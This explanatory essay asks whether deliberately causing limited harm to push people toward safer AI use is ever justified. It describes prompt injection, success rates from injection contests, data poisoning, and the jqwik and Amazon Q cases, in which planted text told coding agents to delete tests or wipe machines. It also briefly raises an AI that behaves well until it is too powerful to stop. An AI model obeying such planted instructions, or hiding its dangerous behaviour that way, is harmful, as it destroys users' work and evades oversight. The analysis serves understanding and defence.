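# Is it legitimate to cause limited harm on purpose to make people use AI more safely?

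## What is protest sabotage against careless AI use?

Protest sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting something to object to a practice or change it. Factory workers have sabotaged machines, and programmers have sabotaged their own software. Since about 2025, a few people who dislike how others use AI have targeted AI systems. They have put hostile instructions into software that AI programs read, planted a destructive prompt in a company's AI product, and fed false data to programs that gather training material from the web.

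The debatable acts are those meant to cause bounded harm, meaning harm that the person responsible intends to keep small, limited to certain targets, or reversible. An attack on a hospital's computers is clearly wrong. Deleting a few test files that belong to someone who let an AI work unsupervised is harder to judge, and programmers have argued bitterly about it.

### How text turns into an instruction

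An AI agent is an AI model that acts on a computer, for example by running commands or editing files, rather than only answering questions. It is built on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model receives all its information as text, including the developer's rules, the user's request, and the contents of each file or web page the agent opens. Its basic design does not separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

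In prompt injection, someone places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system treats the text as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If an applicant's CV contains a line telling the model to approve it, the recruiter's software passes that line along as data, but the model may follow it as an instruction.

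Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into an innocent field on a web page and the database ran it. Engineers fixed it with a way of writing queries that stops the database from interpreting supplied data as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark outside material as data, but both methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. The post compares the model to a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers. In the worst case, the outsider could do anything the agent's tools allow.

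Agents constantly read text from outside sources, and coding agents do so most of all. Programmers build software largely out of packages, ready-made components that other people write and publish, and each package brings its own documentation, code and messages. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on how such agents rank what they read, describes two ways text reaches the model. The agent's software delivers certain project files as instructions to follow, while ordinary code arrives as the result of opening a file. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the packages that coding agents choose, cites an experiment in which Bagmar and Saraf tricked an agent into installing a malicious package by altering a project's documentation. Office and household agents face the same risk from web pages, documents and emails.

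*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models. Every model was sometimes misled, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contestants knew more about each agent's situation than a real attacker normally would, so these rates are an upper limit on how vulnerable those models were to a single attempt. The models date from 2025, and newer ones do better, though unevenly. According to the July 2026 figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers who had fifteen tries got through to Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and to the weakest GPT-5.6 variant in 43.9%. With a single try against Opus 5, the rate was 0.2%. At that rate, if ten thousand agents read the same text, about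 twenty would follow it.

### What makes a deployment careless

Careless deployment means using an AI system without the checks, limits or review that its known failures call for. For example, someone might connect an agent to a mailbox that also holds bank statements, tell it to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", and leave it unattended. If a stranger's email contains instructions addressed to the agent, the agent might send the stranger the statements. This example closely follows one in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), which warns against such broad instructions. OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the access its task needs, ask for specific things, and read what it proposes before confirming.

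The word "known" in the definition matters because a person who ignores a published warning has a weaker complaint than one whom nobody could have warned. But a careful user can be fooled too. OpenAI says in the current version of its page that its guidance "may not prevent every prompt injection". So an agent may follow a planted instruction even if its user was careful, and anyone who plants one to punish carelessness will have trouble telling careless users from careful ones.

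### From refusal to destruction

Sabotage by software authors is older than AI agents. Protestware is software that its maintainer, the person in charge of its upkeep, has changed to express a protest. *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (Cheong, Kula and Treude, 2023) divides it into a benign form, which raises awareness without causing harm, and a malignant form, which damages or takes over a user's device without the user's knowledge or consent. The maintainer of node-ipc, a widely used library, produced both. Versions released in March 2022 tried to overwrite files on computers in Russia and Belarus with a heart symbol, while a module by the same maintainer only left a message of peace on the user's desktop. *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (2024) compares a similar pair: colors.js, whose maintainer sabotaged it in a dispute over big companies' use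 of unpaid work, and es5-ext, which showed a call for peace on machines set to Russian time zones.

Two categories are too few for protests against AI, which run from a polite notice to an order to delete files. Arranged by the harm they set out to do, the acts form a ladder:

1. Open refusal: a website's owner blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, as more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do by July 2025.
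2. A canary instruction, a harmless instruction whose only effect is to reveal that an AI system followed it without human review: a project asks any AI system to add an odd word to what it submits, and the word turns up.
3. Wasting a crawler's time: Nepenthes, a tool released in January 2025, leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages, a device known as a crawler tarpit.
4. Corrupting data: a service called Poison Fountain hands crawlers text and code with deliberate errors in them.
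5. Ordering destruction: in May 2026 the author of jqwik, a testing library for the Java language, made it print an instruction telling coding agents to delete the tests and code that belong with it.

Corrupting data in this way is called data poisoning, which means putting false or corrupted material where someone may collect it to train an AI model. Poisoned pages and planted instructions are both booby-trapped content, meaning text, code or data that seems ordinary to a human but is meant to make an AI system that consumes it fail or misbehave. A planted instruction acts within minutes on an agent already at work on one user's machine, while poisoned data acts months later, if at all, through a model that thousands of people may use.

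The figures for Cloudflare and the descriptions of both tools come from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those, or 4.6%, involved data poisoning. In the communities devoted to debating AI, the largest group concerned image cloaking, in which artists alter their pictures slightly so that models learn the wrong thing from them or nothing useful. These figures count posts, and the search missed most posts that described an action without naming a tool, so they cannot show how many people did anything. They do suggest that only a minority have favoured the harsher acts. OSnews, a technology news site sympathetic to the protesters, presented jqwik as an escalation from what it called "fairly benign things", such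 as bans, blockers and mazes.

The ladder ranks acts by what people try to do, and their actual effects can rank differently. A tarpit is meant only to waste a crawler's time, yet Zhang and colleagues found a page from Nepenthes in FineWeb, a published collection of training text, where it became a very small amount of bad data. An order to destroy something may have no effect if every agent that reads it ignores it.

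### Open or covert, whose property, and who is hit

Two acts on the same rung can still deserve different judgments, depending on whether the people at risk could see a warning. A visible warning lets people stay away, which is why protesters tend to insist that they acted openly. The maintainer of node-ipc defended that project as "public, documented, licensed and open source". But code can be all of those things and still surprise nearly everyone, since few people read the source of the packages they install. To count as open, an act has to be visible to the people it puts at risk. This is harder with agents, because a user often sees only the agent's closing summary. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an attack generally succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the final reply.

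Some cases are easy to sort by ownership. Artists who cloak their pictures alter their own work, and site owners who send crawlers into a maze do it on their own servers. The outsider who got a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding assistant, Q, in July 2025 tampered with someone else's product. Protestware falls in between, because maintainers change code they have the right to change, but it then runs on other people's computers, next to their files. Readers of OSnews disagreed about such changes. One likened an author's attack on unapproved uses of a library to repossession. Another answered that an author who publishes under an open-source licence has given up the right to approve uses. The second reader has the stronger argument about permission, because open-source licences let people use the code for any purpose. But that permission doesn't settle whether the author owes users anything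 in return.

Even when protest sabotage is aimed at the careless user, it can also harm colleagues on the same project, customers, and downstream users, meaning anyone who relies on software or data made by others, often without knowing it. Cheong and colleagues imagine a volunteer whose few lines of protest code disable life-support machines in hospitals. The example is extreme, and no protest against AI has had such a result. But it shows how sabotage differs from a strike or a march, where the people taking part can usually see whom they might harm. *In War and Peace* (2022), an early study of the protests over Ukraine, listed who is affected, and what relationship they have with the maintainer, if any, among the questions that research had yet to answer. It also found only a "thin line" between protestware and malware.

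### Making AI use safer, or opposing it

Most discussion of these acts mixes two aims. One is to make AI use safer by getting people to limit what agents can access, review what they produce, and stop trusting text from strangers. The other is to oppose AI use altogether, which some protesters do because they think the technology exploits other people's work, threatens their jobs or does too much damage in other ways. A person can hold both aims, and one act can serve both, but the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what would end the protest. If every agent ran under tight limits and a human checked its work, a protester who wanted safety would have succeeded, but one who opposes AI would have as much to object to as before.

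In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Johannes Link, who wrote jqwik, describes the planted instruction as self-defence and says it was "meant to make an Anti-AI point" to people who use coding agents. Link adds that there is no evidence the instruction ever worked as written, but still counts the mission a full success. That makes sense given Link's aim, since the message got through, but it would be a success for safety only if some people also changed how they run their agents. Much of the activity that Zhang and colleagues counted also has little to do with careless users. In the communities devoted to the quarrel, 55.8% of the actions targeted the crawling of web pages or training data, and artists there mainly complain about imitation of their style, use of their work without consent, and lost income.

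An argument for one aim may therefore not support the other. If a small loss today teaches users to add checks that will prevent a large loss tomorrow, that justifies harming only people who lack those checks, and only until they add them. It doesn't justify driving careful users away from AI as well, because they have no lesson to learn. The argument also weakens as models improve. The Decoder reported that attackers failed in all 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browsing agent. A planted instruction now mostly affects people with weaker models, some of whom may have chosen by price and been as careful as anyone else.

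The reverse inference also fails. If AI companies did wrong by training on people's work without asking, an author has good reason to refuse to cooperate with them, and perhaps to do more than refuse. But that doesn't show that deleting a stranger's files makes anyone safer, and the stranger may have had no say in how the companies trained their models.

The appeal to safety therefore has to succeed on its own. It is the more interesting of the two because the person making it claims to be helping the people they hurt. They see others using AI in a way that risks a serious accident, and deliberately cause a limited harm to make them stop. When, if ever, is that harm justified?

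## What happened in the jqwik and Amazon Q cases?

Whether a small, deliberate harm can be justified depends partly on what happened when people tried it, and two cases have an unusually full public record. In May 2026, jqwik's developer put a destructive instruction into his own software library, and in July 2025, an intruder put one into Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Nobody has shown that anyone lost files in either case, though both caused an uproar and some of the people who joined in assumed that someone had.

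### An order to delete, in a testing library

Programmers use jqwik to test software written in Java. An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether a function sorts a particular list correctly. With jqwik, the programmer writes a rule that should hold for every list, and the library generates many lists to find one that breaks it. These rules are stored among the programmer's own files, and anyone who deletes them destroys the programmer's work, not that of Johannes Link, the library's sole developer.

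The jqwik project is about ten years old and fairly small. In December 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed it with 634 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) and 64 forks (copies others made to modify). Neither figure measures how many people run jqwik. Many projects download their packages automatically, and some receive a package only because another one they use depends on it.

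Link had publicly objected to generative AI for months before the release. In a November 2025 blog essay, he argued that its harms outweigh its benefits. According to the technology news site TechSpot, his concerns were high energy use, electronic waste, misinformation, and unsettled questions about intellectual property. Better supervision of coding agents would resolve hardly any of these concerns.

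On 25 May 2026 Link released version 1.10.0 through Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. Whenever someone ran their tests with this version, jqwik printed an extra line with instructions for AI agents to delete the library's tests and code. A person watching the tests run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, would not see the line, but it stayed in saved logs and in the text that a coding agent receives. The security company Snyk's analysis, *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), calls this the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection against the projects that depend on a package.

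The sabotaged versions of node-ipc, an earlier case of protestware, overwrote files themselves, whereas jqwik's code only printed text. For anything to be deleted, an agent would have had to treat the printed sentence as a command, and someone would have had to give that agent permission to delete. Much of the later argument was about how far this excused Link.

### The report and the reply

Two days later a Java developer, Ramon Batllet, noticed an odd line in a project's logs. The new version had arrived through Dependabot, a service that automatically proposes updates to the packages a project uses. Batllet's team worried at first that an attacker had broken into jqwik. They took the released file apart, found the code that printed the line, and saw from its name that Link had written it for coding agents.

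Batllet then opened a report on jqwik's GitHub page. He asked Link to add a note to the documentation, add a setting to control the line, or replace the destructive instruction with a harmless one, which he thought would test an agent's robustness just as well. His complaint, which TechSpot quotes at length, was about the form of the protest, and he did not ask Link to drop the idea. If an agent obeyed the destructive instruction, he wrote, "the party that bears the cost is not the agent" but the person whose work it destroyed.

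Batllet was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Snyk, it flagged the line on the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the jqwik file. Batllet sent a second report to Anthropic, describing the incident as a useful real-world example for testing agents.

The conversation with Link went badly. According to OSnews, Link was willing to discuss the line but first wanted to know whether he was talking to a chatbot or a person. Thom Holwerda, who wrote the OSnews article, was sure that Batllet's long posts came from an AI. A reader who had read the posts disagreed, and found them respectful and clear about the problem. Others in the thread were harsher, calling the line childish and possibly illegal. Link answered, "Go ahead, sue me for my openly communicated resistance." The discussion closed the same day. By then Link had added a paragraph about the line to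 the user guide but had left the line itself unchanged.

Batllet's project stopped using jqwik. In a comment that an OSnews reader reposted, he said that the instruction was destructive, that it was hidden from people but not from machines, and that the maintainer had released it knowingly. He concluded that if a maintainer was willing to do that, his team could not keep running that person's code every time it built its software. A co-maintainer of a widely used Java database driver also said he would look for another testing library.

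### The milder version and Link's account

The story spread over the next two days. Link told the press in a short email that he was "getting threats from many sides" and would not comment further until he had spoken to a lawyer. The emails and posts that have become public don't show who made the threats or what they contained.

On Friday 29 May, Link released version 1.10.1. The new text tells AI agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and no longer mentions deleting anything. It also stays on the screen unless the user hides it. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* relays a Gizmodo report that the project's website advised people to stop using 1.10.0. That version later disappeared from Maven Central.

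Within two days, Link had done some version of everything Batllet asked for. The milder text is still a prompt injection, as Snyk points out, and it could still cause trouble because an agent that ignores test results may leave a real fault in place. But people can know about it in advance, and it doesn't put anyone's files at risk.

Link gave his account on 9 June in the essay *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair*, where he called the line self-defence. Whether it was self-defence depends on who would have suffered the damage. He described how the affair had hurt him personally and professionally, but he did not disown the act.

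### How open was it?

Link defends the change largely by saying that it was public and came with a warning, and in a sense both are true. He published the code under his own name, and the part that printed the line had a name that described its purpose. Anyone who compared the new version's source with the old one could have found it.

The warning is harder to assess because accounts of it conflict. Snyk reports that the original release notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour, and some critics said Link hadn't documented the change anywhere. But Batllet, who had reason to stress any lack of warning, acknowledged that the notes strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents. This line appeared under "Breaking Changes", the usual heading for changes that may stop existing projects from working. Link therefore announced a policy in the notes but left out the order to delete, and explained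 that order only after Batllet had found it.

Link's warning was arguably adequate even though it didn't explain why people should keep agents away from jqwik. A programmer who read it in the notes and followed it would have been safe without knowing what the line said.

But people decide how seriously to take a warning by what they think will happen if they ignore it. "Strongly discouraged" sounds like an author's preference, or a hint that the library may work poorly with agents. Few programmers would guess from that phrase that their own tests were at risk. Those who received the update automatically may never have opened the notes, and those who got jqwik through another package may not have known they were using it.

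Hiding the line further weakens the claim of openness. The user guide said this was done to spare human readers a distraction, which may well have been Link's reason. But it also hid the line from the people who might have stopped an agent from acting on it, while the agent could still read it. Batllet found it only because he was reading a saved log. Link was open about his opposition to coding agents, but until 27 May he said little about what he had done to act on it.

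### What programmers made of it

HD Moore, a veteran security researcher who runs the company runZero, distinguished this case from other protestware. He told reporters that other developers had put destructive code into their projects for political reasons, but that this case "just seems mean". He objected that the instruction was hidden and that it covered tests users had written. The second objection is also a reply to the OSnews reader who had compared the line to repossession, since a lender who repossesses a car doesn't also take the driver's belongings.

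Holwerda took the opposite view, writing on OSnews that it is "your own stupid fault" if you let an AI bring in someone else's code without knowing what it does and the code causes trouble. One of his readers asked whether he would say the same about XZ Utils, a compression tool in which an engineer discovered in 2024 that someone had planted a secret way into other people's computers. The comparison is unfair to Link in some ways, since he used his own name and wanted no access to anyone's machine. But it exposes a weakness in Holwerda's argument, because blaming people for whatever their unread packages do would excuse almost any attack through a package.

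On Slashdot, a reader who regularly uses coding agents thanked Link, arguing that an agent that obeys such a line would also obey a thief's instructions, and that its owner is better off finding out from jqwik. Others said the line was only text, which no sensible program has to obey. Opponents replied that Link had written it for programs that might obey it. One supporter compared giving an agent the power to delete files to letting a dog loose in a kindergarten, where the person who brought the dog is responsible if it bites. A critic answered that someone who hides a malicious instruction is more like someone who trains the dog to bite.

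Both may be right, because two people can be at fault for the same loss. Someone who lets an agent delete files without supervision takes a foolish risk, but that does not excuse someone who tries to cause the loss by ordering the agent to delete the files.

Supporters also praised the line for conflicting reasons. Some liked it because they thought it was harmless, since any decent agent would ignore it. Others liked it because it would finally punish careless programmers, which it could do only by causing harm.

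Some readers thought Link was legally protected because open-source licences usually state that the software comes without any warranty. Others on both sites answered that such clauses cover mistakes, that courts treat deliberate damage differently, and that the outcome depends on national law. No court appears to have considered the question for jqwik. One Slashdot reader published a copy of the library with the line removed, as its licence allows.

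### Did any agent obey?

Snyk looked into the effects a week after the release and found them limited. It describes only one run in detail, Batllet's, in which Claude Code refused. Link's own account is consistent with this.

The news digest The Executive Brief, however, reported that agents had obeyed the line and deleted tests, forcing Link to back down. Someone also posted on jqwik's GitHub page that the library had destroyed months of work, but other programmers found this hard to believe, and at least one dismissed it as fake. Neither claim comes with evidence like Batllet's, such as a log that others could check, and both conflict with what Link and Snyk report.

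A disaster is very unlikely, because its victim would have had every reason to speak up, but a few small deletions could have gone unnoticed. Most programmers keep their work in a version control system, which records every change and can restore deleted files, so someone whose agent removed a few tests might have restored them without asking why. Snyk advised anyone who had run an agent with 1.10.0 to check those records for deletions they couldn't explain.

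One refusal is also weak evidence about agents in general. Batllet's agent recognized the line, but he was using a strong model. Weaker models are much worse at resisting planted instructions, so an agent using one might have followed it.

### A wiping prompt in Amazon's product

The Amazon case came ten months earlier. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that can be installed as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Amazon keeps the extension's code public on GitHub, where anyone can read it and suggest changes, but only people with Amazon's permission are supposed to be able to make them.

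On 13 July 2025 an outsider got a change into Amazon Q's code. The change contained a prompt telling an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources, meaning the machines they rent from a company like Amazon and the data stored there. Nobody at Amazon caught it, and the company released it to users on 17 July in version 1.84.0.

The intruder told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", measures that look protective but don't protect (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). They claimed that they had gained access after simply submitting a proposed change, and that they could have done far more damage with that access. Amazon's investigation partly supports this account. It found that a credential used to build the extension had more permissions than it should have, which let the intruder put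 code directly into the product.

Amazon learned of the problem from outside security researchers. On the evening of 23 July, its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), published a notice titled *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The notice originally said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification", and that the issue had not affected any end users. Amazon released a clean version of the extension, 1.85.0, within a day and withdrew the old one so that nobody else could install it.

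Two days later AWS revised the notice and was much more open about what had happened. It acknowledged that the intruder had added malicious code and that Amazon had distributed it with the extension. AWS said a syntax error, a mistake in how the code was written, had kept it from running, so it had changed nothing in any customer's systems. The security company Nudge Security also reported Amazon's assurance that no customer resources had been harmed and that the intruder no longer had access.

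Critics complained that Amazon had been slow to tell its customers what had happened, and the two versions of the notice support that complaint. The bad code was on the computer of everyone who had installed version 1.84.0, but a customer who read only the first notice could easily have concluded that it never left Amazon. In the revised notice, Amazon told everyone who had installed that version to remove it and any copies made from it. Amazon can fairly reply that nobody lost files because of the delay. But its customers had reason to want to judge the danger for themselves, and for two days the account they had was misleading.

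### Broken on purpose or by accident?

Sources agree that the prompt in Amazon's extension was unlikely to wipe anything, but they disagree about why. Some reports, relying on the intruder's account, say the prompt was deliberately defective and meant as a warning, to see how Amazon would respond. AWS attributes the failure to the syntax error and doesn't say whether the error was intentional.

These accounts can both be true, since a person can write a syntax error on purpose. AWS's engineers could tell from the code that it would fail, but they could hardly tell whether its author wanted it to. The intruder knows, but has an obvious motive to give the more flattering account, and a vandal whose code had failed by accident could give the same one. The intruder's remark that they could have done much worse doesn't settle the question either, because someone who held back from the worst may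 still have tried to do something bad.

If the intruder broke the prompt deliberately, the act was close to a demonstration exploit, an attack carried out or published to prove that a weakness is real. It would still have been a break-in that alarmed many people, but the intruder would have taken care to protect their files. If the error was accidental, the intruder tried to send a working order to wipe computers to a very large number of strangers, and a typing mistake prevented the damage. The public evidence doesn't rule out either explanation.

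### How the two cases compare

| | jqwik | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|
| Whose software | Link's own library | Amazon's product, changed without permission |
| Stated motive | Opposition to generative AI and to coding agents | Exposing weak security at Amazon |
| Openness | Named author and public code; a general warning, but no notice of the deletion order until a user found it | An intruder known by a username; no warning to users |
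| People exposed | An unknown number who ran agents with version 1.10.0 | An unknown share of nearly one million installs |
| Proven damage | No confirmed deletions | No changes to customer resources, according to AWS |

Institutions treated the two acts differently mainly because of who owned the software. Amazon's problem got an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, because an outsider had exploited a fault that Amazon could name and fix. Snyk notes that the jqwik line doesn't fit that list well, because the library was doing what its maintainer wanted. No one had decided how Maven Central should handle hostile text in a genuine release, either. But it makes little difference to the person whose files are at risk whether the order to delete them came from an outsider or from the software's owner.

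The Amazon Q break-in has a better claim to be about safety than the jqwik change, even though Link had every right to change jqwik and the intruder was not allowed to touch Amazon's product. The intruder complained about carelessness that Amazon could fix by controlling its own code better, while Link objected to AI itself.

Yet the Amazon Q prompt targeted the wrong people, if the aim was to punish carelessness. Amazon had been careless, but the prompt would have wiped the computers of its customers, who had only installed an official update. Limiting what an agent reads from strangers would not have helped them, since the instruction came inside the assistant they trusted. Users of jqwik could at least have avoided the danger by heeding the warning, or reduced it by keeping the agent away from files it did not need to change.

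Both acts made work for other people, even though no files are known to be missing. Batllet's team had to find out whether an attacker had got into their software. Amazon had to investigate the break-in, replace credentials and issue a new version, and its customers had to check their installations and update. After the jqwik case, Snyk advised developers to search their package lists and logs and to review recent work by their agents. Nobody has added up the hours this work took. Careful people spent as much time on it as careless ones, and probably more, since a careless user is less likely to check.

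The two cases also differ in what prevented worse harm. In the only documented jqwik run, the files survived because Claude Code refused the order, which was Anthropic's doing and not Link's. In Amazon's case, files survived because the code was broken, and only the intruder knows whether that was deliberate.

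## Can a small harm be justified by a larger harm it may prevent?

People who defend sabotage as a way to make AI use safer usually argue that it is the lesser of two harms. The Slashdot reader who thanked Link for the jqwik line gave a short version of the argument. In full, it has four premises:

1. People who deploy AI carelessly ignore warnings until something breaks.
2. If they carry on, something will eventually break badly.
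3. A small failure now would make them change, and would cost far less than the large one.
4. When causing a small harm is the best way to prevent a much larger one, it is right to cause it.

It can therefore be right to cause the small failure.

Almost everyone accepts that causing a small harm is sometimes justified if it prevents a larger one. Someone who shoves a stranger out of the way of a van, and breaks the stranger's wrist, has done the right thing. But in that case the van is clearly about to hit the stranger, the shove is almost sure to work, a shout would come too late, and the person who is hurt would otherwise have died. Someone who plants a destructive instruction in shared software can rarely be sure that any of these conditions holds.

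### A test for the argument

Suppose careless use of AI will lead to a large loss, H, unless people change how they use it. A protester can commit sabotage, which does harm h, provokes a backlash that does further harm b, and has probability p1 of bringing about the change. Or the protester can use the best harmless alternative, such as publishing a warning, which has probability p0 of bringing about the same change. The harm b includes whatever people lose through their reaction to the sabotage, for example if they stop listening to genuine security warnings.

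With sabotage, the expected loss is h + b + (1 − p1) × H, because the harm and the backlash happen either way and the large loss still happens if nobody changes. With the harmless alternative, the expected loss is (1 − p0) × H. Sabotage does better only if its total is lower, which simplifies to:

**(p1 − p0) × H > h + b**

As an invented example, let H be 10,000 lost working days, h 200 days, b 50 days and p1 5%. If a harmless protest would have had no effect, p0 is zero and the sabotage prevents an expected loss of 500 days. That is more than the 250 days of h and b combined, so the sabotage passes the test. If a harmless protest would have had a 4% chance of working, the sabotage adds only one percentage point, which prevents an expected loss of 100 days, and it fails. The sabotage breaks even when p0 is 2.5%.

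In both cases the act does the same damage and is just as likely to work. The verdict changes only because of what else the protester could have done. Defenders of sabotage tend to compare it with doing nothing, which amounts to assuming that p0 is zero. One failed polite request doesn't show that p0 is zero, because there may be better harmless options, such as the substitute instruction that Batllet proposed to Link.

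H should include only the losses that the change in practice would prevent. If an agent deletes someone's tests, they may start making better backups. Backups protect them from losing files, but won't stop the same agent from sending their bank statements to a stranger.

The protester also has to estimate all these quantities in advance, and h is hard to estimate for an instruction that will reach an unknown number of computers. Honest mistakes don't cancel out, because if fifty angry programmers each make these estimates, some will be far too optimistic by chance, and they are the most likely to go ahead.

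An act must pass this test to be defended as the lesser harm, but it may still be wrong if it passes, because the test adds up everyone's losses regardless of who suffers them. A loss of 200 days would count the same whether it fell on careless people, careful people, or people who never used AI.

### The climber who is bound to fall

Some philosophers have asked whether early AI failures might be better than late ones, though they have in mind disasters that kill people. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but one from much higher could kill her, so they conclude that giving her the chalk would be wrong.

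They then apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that a serious failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so it seems that they shouldn't make AI safer.

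Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which an apparently sound argument leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Even at face value, this argument supports only withholding help. It gives a bystander a reason to withhold chalk from the climber, but the paper doesn't propose pulling the climber off the rock. The moral premise wouldn't support that anyway, because a rule against making things worse doesn't permit doing whatever would make things better. Justifying sabotage would take a stronger rule, such as that people should always do what has the best expected result. The paper assumes that rule in an earlier, simpler version of the argument, but applies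 it only to decisions about safety measures.

One of its other examples counts against sabotage. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and people can stop only the attack on the village. If they do, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town. They should still save the village, because the town and the city will suffer either way. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that with AI nobody can be so sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. An early loss is therefore worth having only if it makes the later loss smaller or less likely. If programmers restore their deleted tests and carry on as before, they suffer both the small loss and the large one.

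The climber analogy also fits most careless deployment poorly. Users who limit what an agent can access make its failures both less frequent and less damaging. The paper compares such measures to handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she falls. It accepts that these measures could be a great idea.

Better resistance to prompt injection may lead people to take more risks with an agent. If an agent follows planted instructions only once in 500 attempts, its owner may give it access to the whole company's email and stop reading its summaries, so the rare failure does more damage. This worry is reasonable, but people can address it by keeping the limits in place as agents improve, without deliberately making an agent fail.

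### Causing, allowing and making use of an accident

Two of these philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, make a more practical proposal with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive the development of extremely powerful AI. One is a lasting ban on research that makes AI more capable, and they think accidents are one of the most plausible routes to such a ban.

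In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody steps in to stop AI from becoming more capable, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using the accidents that do happen to build support for a ban, rather than leaving the city undefended. Preventing a particular accident avoids the harm it would do and may make hardly any difference to the chance of a ban.

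Someone could easily go from this proposal to sabotage, so it helps to distinguish between causing an accident, allowing one, and making use of one. A programmer might let an agent delete anything in a shared project. Someone who plants text that makes the agent delete the tests causes the accident. A colleague responsible for reviewing the agent's work allows it if they see the deletion coming and keep quiet. Someone who hears about the loss afterwards and persuades the team to restrict the agent makes use of the accident without harming anyone.

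Replying to critics in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues wrote that "nothing in our proposal supports causing accidents to happen", and that causing accidents would raise extra ethical issues. They also denied that they support allowing accidents. They argue that everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In the morally relevant sense, they say, a person typically allows an accident when others ordinarily expect that person to help and the person knows they could have prevented it.

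That definition is sensible, but one of their own suggestions comes close to meeting it. They say that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer laws that hold companies liable after an accident over laws that require a licence before release, though they acknowledge that liability laws are less likely to prevent accidents. An official who chose a liability law for this reason would have a duty to protect the public and would know that a licensing law might have done so.

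Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, considers a similar official, a regulator who believes that only an accident will win enough support for a ban and therefore doesn't insist on strong safety measures. Vredenburgh argues that this regulator seems to be using the victims as a mere means, since the regulator intends the accident for the sake of its effects. According to the doctrine of double effect, a regulator who kept the rules equally loose to help the economy grow would not be using them in this way. On that view, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees, even when it would be wrong to aim at it. The problem, for Vredenburgh, is that anyone who accepts these principles can't arrange the accident that would lead to a ban, and has to leave humanity's survival largely to luck.

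A saboteur has less excuse than Vredenburgh's regulator, because the saboteur causes the harm as well as intending it. The supporters who thought Link's line was harmless would deny that any harm was intended. That may be a fair defence of someone's motives, but it is incompatible with the lesser-harm argument, which holds that people learn only when something breaks. Anyone who makes that argument needs people to learn from the victim's loss, so they can't also call the loss an unwanted side effect.

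Even people who judge acts purely by their results, and so say that none of this matters, have to count the reactions of everyone who thinks it does, because those reactions make the backlash larger.

### Objections to welcoming accidents

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred read the leveraging proposal as a plan to allow accidents as well as use them, a reading rejected by those who made the proposal. Sterri and Skjelbred object on ethical grounds that the plan would make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a distant goal, a ban that might never happen and might turn out to be unnecessary. They doubt that it is permissible to impose such a risk for so uncertain a benefit, and say that the proposal includes no argument that it is.

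This objection also reveals a weakness in the inequality. If H is the death of all eight billion people, an act that makes survival more likely by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives, and would pass the test even if it killed 7,000 people. But nobody can measure whether a protest changes the odds of survival by one in a million, or even tell whether it helps or hurts. With an H that large, a slightly optimistic estimate is enough for almost any act to pass. The test is more useful for ordinary losses such as deleted work and leaked data, where people can at least compare their estimates with past incidents.

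Sterri and Skjelbred also have practical objections. Accidents are unpredictable, and companies that profit from AI can describe a fatal one as a fixable technical fault. There may never be a serious warning if a dangerous AI system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. They also point out that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to use it convincingly as an argument for safety; this would be even harder for someone who caused the accident.

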